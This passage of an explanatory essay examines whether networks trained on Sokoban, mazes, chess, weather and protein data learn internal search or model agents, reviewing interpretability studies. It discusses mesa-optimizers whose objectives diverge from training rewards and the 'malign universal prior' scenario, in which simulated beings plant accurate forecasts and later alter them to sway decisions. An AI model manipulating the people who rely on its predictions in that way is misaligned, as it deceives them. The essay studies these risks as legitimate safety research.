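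Nothing in the formula refers to agents. Search is useful because the instances vary, and physical problems can vary as much as people do. But this advantage depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. A rule such as "don't push a box into a corner" helps in thousands of different puzzles. If a thousand instances fall into ten families, and one set of rules works throughout each family, the situation is closer to N = 10, where tailored rules do better than search.

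Hubinger and colleagues also consider how the training method affects whether a network learns to search. A preference for short solutions favours search, because a general maze-solving routine can be shorter than the list of turns for one very long maze. A penalty on running time works against search, because retrieving a stored answer is faster. Memory that lasts from one step to the next favours search, because it gives the network longer to compute.

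### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A program generates the levels, and nothing in them acts except the player. In 2019 Arthur Guez and co-workers used reinforcement learning to train a network called the DRC to play it. They gave the network no model of the game and no search procedure, but it was recurrent, meaning that it carried activations over from one step to the next. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, as a planner would.

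In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it, whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one.

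Bush and colleagues then altered the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never steps here" to the activations on the short path, and also added a direction that pointed the player towards the long path. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent when they added random directions of similar size. In 200 levels that offered two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

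These were simple levels made for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used hard levels that a player can't solve greedily. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. When they changed the planned direction of a push, the agent followed the new direction about half the time. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the agent followed any of them, partly because some of the alternatives would have jammed a box.

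The agent also sometimes walked in circles before making a push it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times, so the circling apparently gives the network more time to compute.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which they define as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no mechanism for comparing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found something much closer to search.

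The team traced the plan to particular channels, each holding one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network's weights extend paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can form. If there are two possible paths for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

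The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer. It fits the definition fairly well, since it selects among candidate paths and its weights favour those that join boxes to targets. Its selection criterion also differs slightly from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't record a path's length. Short paths usually win because they are the first to connect a box with a target, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it arose in an environment with no other agent whose goals the network could have copied.

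Most of this evidence comes from one network design, in which the grid of activations matches the grid of the game. That layout makes paths easy for the network to represent and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network, but they regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Mazes and graphs

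Reinforcement learning also produced the network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The study identified 11 channels that track the cheese. Editing them as though the cheese were somewhere else partly redirected the network. Its average score for following the path to the chosen square, where 1 would mean it was certain to do so, was 0.647 after one channel was edited and 0.695 after all 11 were. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more effectively, so it must also track the cheese in other ways. These results show that the network has a goal representation that affects its behaviour, but not whether it computes its route in advance.

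Planning might also arise from prediction alone, without a reward. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues studied transformers trained to predict the solutions of computer-generated mazes. Each example listed the connections between squares in random order, then a start, a destination and the path between them. The two best networks solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of the mazes. In their early layers, both assembled the list into a map, with identifiable features for each connection. By switching on the feature for a missing connection, the researchers could make a network choose a path as though the connection existed. Switching off the feature for a real connection worked less well. As with Othello-GPT, this is good evidence that the networks have a map, but it doesn't show how they use the map to find the path.

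It is unclear whether these data are agent-free, even though no person or animal produced the paths. A perfect goal-seeker would walk the same shortest path to the marked square, and a predictor that ignored the destination would do badly. The destination is part of the input, so the network has to use it but doesn't have to infer it. We can describe the network as predicting a navigator or as calculating the shortest path between two points, and both descriptions give the same predictions. Any collection of solved problems raises this difficulty, because the solutions are products of search, even if a simple program did the searching.

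Small networks don't learn to search very deeply in this way. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes transformers trained from scratch to find the branch of a graph that leads to a goal, without writing out intermediate steps. They solved most graphs in which the goal was three steps away, but their skill fell to almost nothing as the depth or the number of branches increased. In many of their errors, they picked the correct branch first but then failed to complete the path. Even this was more success than Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024, when training on next-token prediction completely failed to produce such planning.

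In theory, transformers could do much better. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with k layers that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for 6 layers and 129 for 10. It also proves that gradient-based training can find this solution, but the proof relies on carefully chosen training data that spell out the steps of the search. Data that give only the final path provide much less guidance on how to find it, which may be why the networks in *The Depth Ceiling* fell so far short.

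### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

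If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on the square where the player's second move will end. Researchers replaced the activations at this square with those from a slightly altered position, which lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Nearly all other squares mattered much less. Replacing the activations at the most influential of them in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 37 percent. A probe could also predict the player's second move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

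Jenner and colleagues chose positions likely to require look-ahead and followed only the best line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles that offered two good lines. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy was low by then. The strength of the effects depended heavily on the type of position. For example, one component was important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but less important in other positions.

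Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified the move the network would output if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, including some mates in two, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, with somewhat weaker effects, and in 97 percent of cases the network's estimate of the winning chances was higher for the move it had dropped. Its late layers tended to favour safe moves over sacrifices. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this tendency, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously lost.

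The network thus combines some search with learned rules of thumb, as in the version of the toy model where search takes steadily more resources. Finding a planning mechanism in such a network doesn't show how often that mechanism determines the output. We also shouldn't assume that a network contains one just because its task seems to need a general procedure. Nikankin and co-workers (2025), cited by Sandmann and colleagues, found that networks can do arithmetic with a large collection of heuristics.

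Chess is also a poor test of what agent-free data can produce, because it has an opponent. A good move has to work against the replies of someone trying to win, so look-ahead must account for those replies. Cruz could decode the opponent's moves from the activations, although disturbing the squares of those moves had no clear effect of its own. The opponent's goal is the same in every game, so the network never has to infer it, but assuming that the opponent will play well is still a simple agent model. Sokoban is therefore better evidence that search can develop without other agents.

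### Where a self-taught player gets its goal

Leela is trained like AlphaZero, Silver and co-workers' program, which learns by playing against itself. As Sandmann and colleagues describe the method, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of who will win. A tree search uses both to decide which continuations to explore, then plays the move it has explored most. When the game ends, training adjusts the predicted result towards the actual result, and the move probabilities towards each move's share of the search's visits. If the network gave two moves 50 percent each, and the search spent 80 of its 100 visits on the first and 20 on the second, the new targets are 80 and 20 percent. The improved network guides a stronger search, which provides better targets for the next round.

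This cycle uses no human games. The rules determine which positions can follow a move, and the score for winning provides the goal. If the designers gave a point for being checkmated and left everything else unchanged, the same procedure would produce a player that tries to lose. Filtering human material out of the data can't remove a goal that comes from the reward. The method also works outside board games, and DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a version of it to find mathematical proofs.

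Training the move probabilities is, in itself, ordinary prediction. But the targets come from a search directed at winning, so the data contain a goal-directed agent even though they contain no people. Jenner and colleagues' version of Leela learned entirely from such searches, which an earlier network had guided. This training resembles algorithm distillation, in which a predictor acquired the goal-seeking behaviour of the systems that generated its data.

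Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building a search procedure into a system might reduce the pressure on the network to learn one. Leela's network learned to look ahead despite the tree search around it. A network without that tree search might have learned to look further ahead, so this doesn't refute the suggestion. But training a network to match the results of a search also creates pressure to do some of that search internally.

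### Agents in the universal prior

All these networks learned to search because searching improved their scores. A stranger argument holds that an ideal predictor would give weight to agents even where they don't improve its predictions. The argument is about the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s as a rule for predicting any data. The rule gives each program that might have produced the data a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts with a weighted average of the rest.

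Paul Christiano argued in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016) that much of this weight may belong to programs that contain intelligent beings. Mark Xu explained the argument more fully in *The Solomonoff Prior Is Malign* (2020). It goes as follows for a predictor of barometer readings.

1. Some short programs compute whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in a few of them.
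2. A program can consist of such a universe together with a rule for reading its output from some easily specified place there.
3. Beings in that universe could work this out. They could arrange for the place to contain accurate forecasts of our barometer, and later change the forecasts to influence a decision that depends on them.
4. Their program might be shorter than the honest one, which has to describe our own universe and then pick out one barometer in it.

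The fourth step is the least obvious. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laws of either universe take 200 bits to describe. Picking out the barometer from everything in our universe takes another 150, so the honest program is 350 bits long. In the other universe, specifying where to read takes 30 bits. The beings there forecast only data that someone will use for an important decision, and if there are 2^90 such sets of data, singling out ours takes another 90 bits. Their program is therefore 320 bits long, and the initial odds favour it by about a billion to one. The barometer's past readings don't change those odds, because both programs predict them equally well. If there were 2^130 important sets of data instead, the odds would favour the honest program by about a thousand to one. Nobody knows the real figures, and they also depend on the programming language used to measure a program's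 length.

Even if the argument is right, forecasting a barometer doesn't require a model of agents. The honest program predicts just as well until the beings interfere, and better afterwards, so modeling the beings doesn't improve the score. The argument is that an ideal predictor could contain dangerous agents even though the task doesn't require them.

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, which is the main reason to doubt that the argument applies to anything real. A program that simulates a universe until intelligent life appears would need far more computation than any computer could provide. The beings would also have to forecast our barometer, so the program would have to do all the work of forecasting as well as simulate them. Suppose that a predictor penalizes a program by one bit for every doubling of its running time. The penalty is then about 399 bits for a program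 that runs for 10^120 steps, but only about 20 bits for a rule of thumb that takes a million steps. An exact simulation of our own universe would also receive a large penalty, which leaves a predictor with limited resources to use approximate rules about pressure and wind.

An agent may not need a universe to evolve in, because a much faster program might reason towards a goal. But such a program would be a learned optimizer of the familiar kind, and it would have to help enough with the task for training to favour it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to disfavour learned optimizers, as they do in the toy model's setting. They also speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a learned optimizer.

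Real training also differs from the universal prior in that it doesn't weigh every possible program. The beings' program would be very hard to reach, because gradient descent would have to pass through unfinished versions of their universe, and a version in which no one has evolved yet wouldn't help forecast tomorrow's air pressure.

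## Does forecasting the weather require a model of agents?

Neural networks now forecast air pressure and other weather variables about as well as the best physics-based models, with much less computation. Researchers who look inside these networks have mostly studied Google DeepMind's GraphCast. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a network that takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. The network then uses its prediction as the current state and repeats the step. Forty steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

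Each state consists of 227 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe. These are temperature, humidity, three components of wind and geopotential (roughly, the height at which the air has a given pressure) at 37 levels, plus five quantities at or near the surface, such as rainfall. The network also receives the terrain, a map of land and sea, the incoming sunlight, and the time of day and year, but not the day of the week or anything about people.

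The training data come from ERA5, a reanalysis, which combines past observations with a physical model to estimate what the atmosphere was doing at each moment. GraphCast learned from the years 1979 to 2017. Its training score is an average of squared errors rather than log loss, but the two are closely related. If a forecaster surrounds each forecast with a bell curve of the right width, lowering the mean squared error from σ₀² to σ² saves

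½ log₂(σ₀² / σ²)

bits per value. The task requires an agent model only if tracking someone's goals would make this saving appreciable.

### Why the present state is nearly enough

The walker in the maze was hard to predict from position alone, because a hidden destination influenced every step. People's plans have a much weaker hold on the weather. They can affect it only by changing the air, the land or the sea, and once they have done so, the change is part of the present state. If X is the complete state and G stands for everyone's goals, then to a close approximation

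P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, G) = P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ).

Statisticians say that the present state "screens off" people's goals, meaning that a forecaster who knows the state can't predict the next one any better by also knowing the goals.

The two sides are not exactly equal. People will do things in the next six hours that the present state doesn't show, and GraphCast's inputs leave out parts of the state that people alter, such as soil moisture and smoke, so knowing people's goals could still add some information. But if lasting hidden purposes mattered much, a longer history should help the network infer them, as the walker's past steps did. *GraphCast* reports that giving the network a third past state helped little. This is modest evidence, since six more hours of history would not reveal a purpose that people pursue over weeks.

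Weather forecasting also seems unlikely to teach a network to plan by rewarding search. The same physics applies everywhere and every day, so one set of rules can serve for all forecasts. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, fixed rules do better than search in this situation. The network also has no actions to choose between.

### How large are the human traces?

Hubinger and colleagues extended their argument to any data that people produced, which includes ERA5 because people built the instruments and decided where to put them. Human activity also leaves traces in the weather itself. A weekly cycle is the clearest example, because no known natural process repeats every seven days.

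Sanchez-Lorenzo, Laux and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing large-scale weekly cycles in meteorological variables*, reviewed 40 analyses that looked for weekly cycles over areas much larger than a city. Of these, 31 found a cycle. Of the 11 they rate as statistically robust, seven found a cycle, mostly in American summers, and the other four, all European, did not. The reported cycles also differ in direction from place to place, and researchers still disagreed about whether large-scale weekly cycles exist at all.

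One analysis in the review, by Gordon in 1994, compared satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere across the Northern Hemisphere by day of the week and found differences of up to 0.02 K between Wednesday and Sunday. Sanchez-Lorenzo and colleagues rate its statistics as weak, but we can still use the figure to estimate how much the effect would matter to a forecaster. Suppose six-hour temperature forecasts have a typical error of 0.5 K, or a mean squared error of 0.25. Being wrong by a further 0.02 K everywhere would raise this to 0.2504 and add about 0.001 bits per value to the loss.

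Even that figure is far too high, because the forecast starts from the present temperature, which already contains most of the weekly difference. The forecaster can miss only the part that builds up in the next six hours. If the 0.02 K accumulates evenly over the twelve steps from Sunday to Wednesday, each step adds less than 0.002 K, and ignoring it raises the forecast's loss by about 0.000008 bits.

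The weekly cycle is clearer in pollution. *Revisiting Aerosol-Cloud Interactions From Weekly Cycles* (Jia, Hasekamp and Quaas, 2024) found that levels of airborne particles and the number of droplets in clouds over central Europe are lowest on Mondays and highest on Fridays. GraphCast forecasts neither quantity. The review *Opportunistic experiments to constrain aerosol effective radiative forcing* describes weekly patterns in everything else as unclear or ambiguous.

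A large weekly cycle would still not require an agent model. A forecaster could add the term

a cos(2πd/7) + b sin(2πd/7),

where d is the day of the week, and fit the two numbers a and b to past data. A table of seven numbers would do the same for a cycle of any shape. People drive to work on Monday for reasons, but the term works without them, just as counting steps predicted the walker on the open line. GraphCast can't easily use even this term. It knows the time of year but not which year it is, and 5 March can fall on any day of the week.

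City heat is a stronger trace of human activity. Nick Earl and co-workers at the University of Melbourne found in more than 50 years of records that the city's mornings are typically 0.3 °C warmer on Thursday or Friday than on Sunday, according to ZME Science. If a forecast's typical error is 0.5 K, missing this whole difference would add about 0.2 bits per value, a substantial amount. But the difference would matter at only a handful of GraphCast's million points, and a table of weekday adjustments for each city would capture it. Predicting the part of a city's heat that is there every day requires only the city's location.

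Irrigation affects the data indirectly. *Irrigation Patterns Resemble ERA-Interim Reanalysis Soil Moisture Additions* (Tuinenburg and de Vries, 2017) examines ERA-Interim, the reanalysis that preceded ERA5. ERA-Interim's physical model did not include irrigation, so it often predicted air temperatures that differed from the observed ones, and an automatic correction adjusted soil moisture to compensate. In irrigated regions, these corrections matched the places and seasons in which farmers water their fields. *Where Does the Irrigation Water Go?* (Wei, Dirmeyer and colleagues, 2013) likewise reports that ERA-Interim contains a stronger irrigation signal than an American reanalysis without such a correction.

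A network trained on a reanalysis may therefore learn that certain plains are cooler and damper in summer than expected from their rainfall. It can learn this from location and time of year, both of which GraphCast receives. If farmers water more in dry spells, the network can also learn to predict damper air shortly after dry weather. For this purpose, a farmer who waters this way is like a thermostat, and "wants the field moist" and "adds water when dry" are equally good descriptions of the farmer's behavior.

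Aircraft trails are similar because they follow regular routes and timetables. Changes in observing instruments alter the errors in the data for years at a time, so a network can treat those errors as part of the background. *GraphCast* found that retraining on more recent years improved the forecasts. Newer instruments and a warming climate might each explain some of that improvement, but the network doesn't need to model why people launched a satellite or burned the fuel.

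Knowing people's goals would improve a forecast most when people break their routines. During a general strike, for instance, a city may be cooler on a Thursday than any table predicts, and a forecaster who had followed the negotiations could have allowed for it. GraphCast couldn't predict the strike, because it would have to infer people's intentions from data about the air, which contain hardly any evidence of them.

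### What researchers have found inside GraphCast

This argument is about the forecasting task. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) examines what a forecasting network represents by training sparse autoencoders on GraphCast. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a few active features. After each of its 16 layers, GraphCast holds 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on the globe. For the eighth layer, one autoencoder described each point with at most 32 active features out of a possible 4,096.

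One feature tracks tropical cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette used the F1 score to measure how well it locates them. This score is high only if a detector finds most of the cyclones and raises few false alarms. The feature scored 0.48 out of 1, although only about one point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone. The best single neuron scored 0.01, no better than chance. Other features track atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air), tropical rain and daytime desert heating.

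Two features rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives as input nor forecasts. If the network infers the ice from its effects on the air, it might also infer hidden human influences, such as irrigation. But sea ice follows the seasons closely, so a feature that tracked only the time of year would also match it fairly well. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that they have shown only a correlation.

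They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly rhythms too, so these rhythms are not evidence that the network has learned anything. They then compared the most active features of the two networks by eye. Those in the untrained copy mainly marked out fixed regions of the globe, while those in the trained network corresponded much better to weather.

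The cyclone feature also affects the forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened or weakened it at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. The forecast storm became stronger or weaker accordingly and followed roughly the same path. Its winds and pressures remained physically consistent with each other except at the strongest setting, which produced a runaway storm.

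Later work suggests that a single feature gives an incomplete picture. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how GraphCast represented 205 cyclones, using five separately trained autoencoders for each layer. Information about a storm's position, intensity and pressure was spread over several features, some of which carried more than one kind. The best position feature in the eighth layer had a typical F1 score between 0.35 and 0.51, depending on the autoencoder. Individual features differed between autoencoders, though the overall arrangement was similar.

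In the deeper layers, the best position feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position. A representation of the future can be a sign of planning in a chess network, but here the state in six hours is the forecast the network is about to output, and the network doesn't use that forecast to choose an earlier step.

In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) turned the activations after every layer into weather maps. For each layer, they fitted a linear conversion to the form that the network's output stage takes as input, then ran that stage to produce a forecast. They did this for GraphCast and two networks of different design, Aurora and ArchesWeather. All three networks determined large weather systems in early layers and smaller details in later ones. The large-scale winds and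 pressures were physically balanced at every layer, while the smaller-scale ones came into balance layer by layer.

This looks like the gradual refinement of one forecast, with no sign of a comparison between alternatives. But it is limited as evidence about agent models, because the output stage can produce only weather maps. It would turn any activations into weather, even those that represented something else.

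### What a list of physical features leaves open

None of these studies looked for a model of agents, and no other published study of a weather network appears to have either. The earlier work that Liu and colleagues survey concerns cyclones and atmospheric rivers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) looked for atmospheric waves and humidity, and notes that researchers have not yet applied interpretability methods extensively to weather networks. Researchers who compare a network's features with weather records will find the features that match the weather, but could miss others.

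They may also overlook features that matter. MacMillan and Ouellette had noticed some that were active at particular points of GraphCast's internal grid, regardless of the weather there. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, identified such features by rotating the weather around the globe and checking which ones stayed in place. Removing one of them increased the error in two-day forecasts of geopotential height by 1.50 metres, or 19 percent, at a level with about half the atmosphere's mass below it. Removing a feature that marked land and covered a similar area made almost no difference.

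Most other features tied to the grid had smaller effects, and it isn't clear what this one does. Gu and Last suggest it might help carry information between regions, but a preliminary test didn't support this. Its importance shows that a feature can matter to the forecast without matching anything on a weather map. If GraphCast did represent something about people, the relevant feature might also have no label, or a misleading one. For example, a feature for irrigated farmland could easily be mistaken for one that responds to damp plains in summer.

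Even a good physical label is only an approximate guide to what a feature does. Gu and Last took a feature associated with convection, the rise of warm, moist air, and returned it to its normal level in forecasts of seven severe storms. This removed a median of 2.5 hectopascals of the storms' deepening, compared with less than 0.1 for features that were active equally often. Strengthening the feature reduced the error in the storms' central pressure by a median of 51 percent, but only when they picked the best amount for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the amount using the other storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, compared with 6.4 for the unaltered forecasts.

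The case that weather forecasting doesn't require a model of agents therefore depends on the argument about the task and on how small the traces of human activity are. The interpretability studies are consistent with it but hardly test it. A simple first test would be to train a probe to predict the day of the week from GraphCast's activations, check it on years not used for training the probe, and repeat the process with an untrained copy of the network. If the probe did better on the trained network, that would show that GraphCast had learned a weekly pattern in human activity, but not that it represented goals. Training a second network on data that includes ships with hidden destinations, as suggested earlier, would show whether the method can detect goals at all.

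### When the forecast depends on decisions

Human behavior matters much more in some tasks close to weather forecasting. *SOCAIRE* (2020) forecasts air quality in Madrid, where nitrogen dioxide levels peak after the rush hour and fall at weekends. Its designers also expected public holidays and long weekends to matter. Forecasts that ignored people would be poor here, but a clock and a calendar still supply most of what a forecaster needs.

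Fires are harder to forecast without a model of agents. *Anthromes displaying evidence of weekly cycles in active fire data* reports weekly cycles in fire activity in types of landscape that cover 70 percent of the world's land. Much of this burning is routine management of fields, pasture and forest, which a model can predict from the calendar. But people also start fires in political protest and in war, and knowing who wants to burn what would help forecast those fires.

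Electricity demand falls somewhere in between. Temperature, the hour and the calendar predict much of what millions of households do, because their individual decisions largely average out. But if a large factory shuts down whenever power becomes expensive, a forecaster can predict its demand better by estimating the price at which production becomes unprofitable. Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of demand can also change the outcome. If a grid operator expects a shortage and pays customers to use less, a good forecast has to account for the operator's response.

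Whether climate projection requires a model of agents depends on whether future emissions are given or must be forecast. The temperature in 2080 depends on decades of decisions about fuel, farming and forests. Climate scientists usually take a path of future emissions as given and compute how the climate would respond, so they don't have to predict those decisions. A network that also had to forecast the emissions would need to predict whether governments will keep their promises, and estimating what each government wants would help.

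## Does predicting protein structure require a model of agents?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, drawn from 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Physics governs the folding, as it governs the weather, and nobody's intentions affect it. But natural selection has shaped the chains over billions of years, and it resembles an agent far more than wind or rain does.

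Networks learn about proteins mainly from two tasks. One is to fill in hidden amino acids. ESM-2, a protein language model developed at Meta, learned from sequences with about 15 percent of their amino acids hidden. Its successor, ESMC, learned from about 2.8 billion sequences. Biohub (2026), the research organisation that released ESMC, says the model's objective is to "predict the amino acids that evolution selects".

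The other task is to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which learned to do this from structures that laboratories had measured. It receives both the sequence and an alignment, which lists the sequences of related proteins so that matching positions line up. ESMFold starts from ESM-2's activations instead of an alignment.

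### How related sequences reveal a contact

Suppose positions 4 and 31 of a protein touch when it folds. Lysine (K) carries a positive charge and glutamate (E) a negative one, so a lysine at position 4 facing a glutamate at position 31 helps hold the protein together. If a mutation turns the lysine into a second glutamate, the two negative charges repel and the protein becomes less stable. Organisms with this mutation leave fewer descendants, unless position 31 changes too. Position 50 is far away in the folded protein and works equally well with leucine (L) or valine (V). The protein's relatives in other species might then look like this.

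| Position 4 | Position 31 | Position 50 | Share of relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | E | L | 25% |
| K | E | V | 25% |
| E | K | L | 25% |
| E | K | V | 25% |

If position 4 is hidden, a predictor that ignores the rest of the sequence has a loss of 1 bit. Using position 50 doesn't reduce the loss, but using position 31 reduces it to zero. If one relative in ten broke the pattern, the loss using position 31 would be 0.469 bits. The same statistics are evidence about the structure, because positions that change together often touch. Real alignments are harder to interpret because two positions may also vary together when both touch a third, or when many of the relatives inherited both from a recent common ancestor. A network has to allow for these possibilities, but none of this involves a goal.

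Protein language models learn about contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that are close together in the folded protein. These models pass information between positions through attention links. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63 percent of the strongest links join amino acids that are in contact, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance.

### Natural selection as an optimizer

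Hubinger and colleagues worried about data from people because people optimize, and natural selection optimizes too. In simple models of evolution with rare mutations, the long-run probability of a sequence s is

P(s) ∝ exp(ν F(s)),

where F(s) is the logarithm of the sequence's fitness and ν grows with the size of the population. MacDermott and colleagues use a formula of the same form to measure goal-directedness, with utility in place of F and competence in place of ν. By that standard, a large population is strongly directed towards fitness. It may also fit Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, since it would adapt if its environment began to favour different sequences. So a predictor of proteins arguably is predicting the products of an agent.

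For the training task, the relevant facts about this agent are those that improve the predictions. A predictor needs F to use the formula, and F depends on whether a sequence folds, stays stable and performs its function. Beliefs help to predict people because people act on what they think is true, even when they are wrong. Selection has no beliefs, since it depends on what actually happens to organisms.

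Selection doesn't plan either. In the example, a lineage can't get from K–E to E–K one mutation at a time without passing through K–K or E–E, which are both unstable. If K–K lowers F by 0.01 and ν is 1,000, K–K will be about 22,000 times rarer than K–E, even when a much better pair lies one mutation beyond it. Selection removes the bad intermediate step no matter where it leads, unlike a walker in a maze who goes left to reach a goal on the right. Populations sometimes cross such gaps, by luck or because both mutations happen together. A predictor that modeled evolution as having foresight would predict too many crossings and score worse.

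A protein's function is closer to a goal. For example, a network can predict hidden amino acids better if it recognises that the protein has to hold a zinc ion. We can call holding zinc the protein's purpose, but the rule "proteins that hold zinc tend to have cysteine or histidine here" gives the same predictions. Similarly, counting steps worked as well as inferring a destination for the walker on the open line.

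### Viruses and immune systems

Arms races are a harder test, because each side changes in response to the other. Suppose that 80 percent of people are immune to variant A of a virus and 10 percent to variant B, and that without immunity each infected person would infect three others. Each person with A now infects 0.6 others on average, and each person with B infects 2.7, so A dies out while B spreads. Once most people have had B, some variant C will have the advantage. Forecasting this requires knowing who is immune to which variants and which mutations leave the virus able to function. The virus doesn't anticipate the antibodies, and immune memory is a record of past infections. When Rajcic and Søgaard's mice bluff over cheese, each has to model the other's model of it, but neither the virus nor the immune system does this.

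A network can predict a protein's shape without representing what the shape is for, even when a virus appears to use the protein to deceive. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* describes proteins from three human herpesviruses that resemble MHC-I, a molecule that our cells use to display fragments of their contents to the immune system. The viral proteins might serve as decoys. A person who sets up a decoy has a view about what the opponent will believe, but a viral decoy can evolve simply because viruses that carry it leave more descendants.

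People's decisions matter to some forecasts about viruses. For example, the strains of influenza that spread next winter depend partly on which vaccines health authorities choose and how many people take them. Estimating what those authorities will choose could improve such a forecast, but it wouldn't help predict the structure of a protein whose sequence is already known.

### Do folding networks search?

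Even natural selection matters only indirectly for structure prediction. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) point out in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that a protein's sequence and the laws of physics determine its structure in a living cell. Some proteins also change shape with their surroundings, but once the sequence is known, its evolutionary history adds little information about the structure. AlphaFold nevertheless becomes much less accurate without the alignment of related sequences. Xu and colleagues' idea of usable information explains why. The structure is implicit in the sequence, as a message is implicit in its encrypted form, and the related sequences make it much easier to compute.

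The physics has a familiar form. At temperature T, a chain in equilibrium takes the shape x with probability

P(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/kT),

where E is the energy of the shape and k is a constant. This is again the form of MacDermott and colleagues' formula, with low energy as the utility. But supposing that a protein wants low energy doesn't help anyone to predict it. The difficult part is to work out E from electric charges, contact with water and other physical details, and a predictor that has done so gains nothing from adding a desire. Their formula for agents also uses expected utility, which depends on what would follow from each decision. The energy depends only on where the atoms are now.

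But finding the lowest-energy shape is a search problem. If each of 100 amino acids could take three orientations, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Each protein is also a new instance of the problem, and in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, having to solve new instances favours a network that learns to search.

Roney and Ovchinnikov present evidence that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function and uses the alignment of related sequences to solve the global part of the search. In their proposal, as described in *Physics* (2022), the American Physical Society's magazine, the alignment leads AlphaFold to a promising region of the energy landscape, and AlphaFold then searches locally for the lowest point. In support, Roney and Ovchinnikov showed that AlphaFold can rank candidate structures by quality without information from related sequences.

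If AlphaFold has learned an energy function and searches for structures that minimize it, it comes close to being a learned optimizer. Both the search and its objective concern only the arrangement of one protein's atoms. A network can therefore learn to search without modelling an agent, as the Sokoban network did. However, the ranking result is better evidence for the energy function than for the search, because a network could judge finished structures well and still produce its own by a fixed series of refinements.

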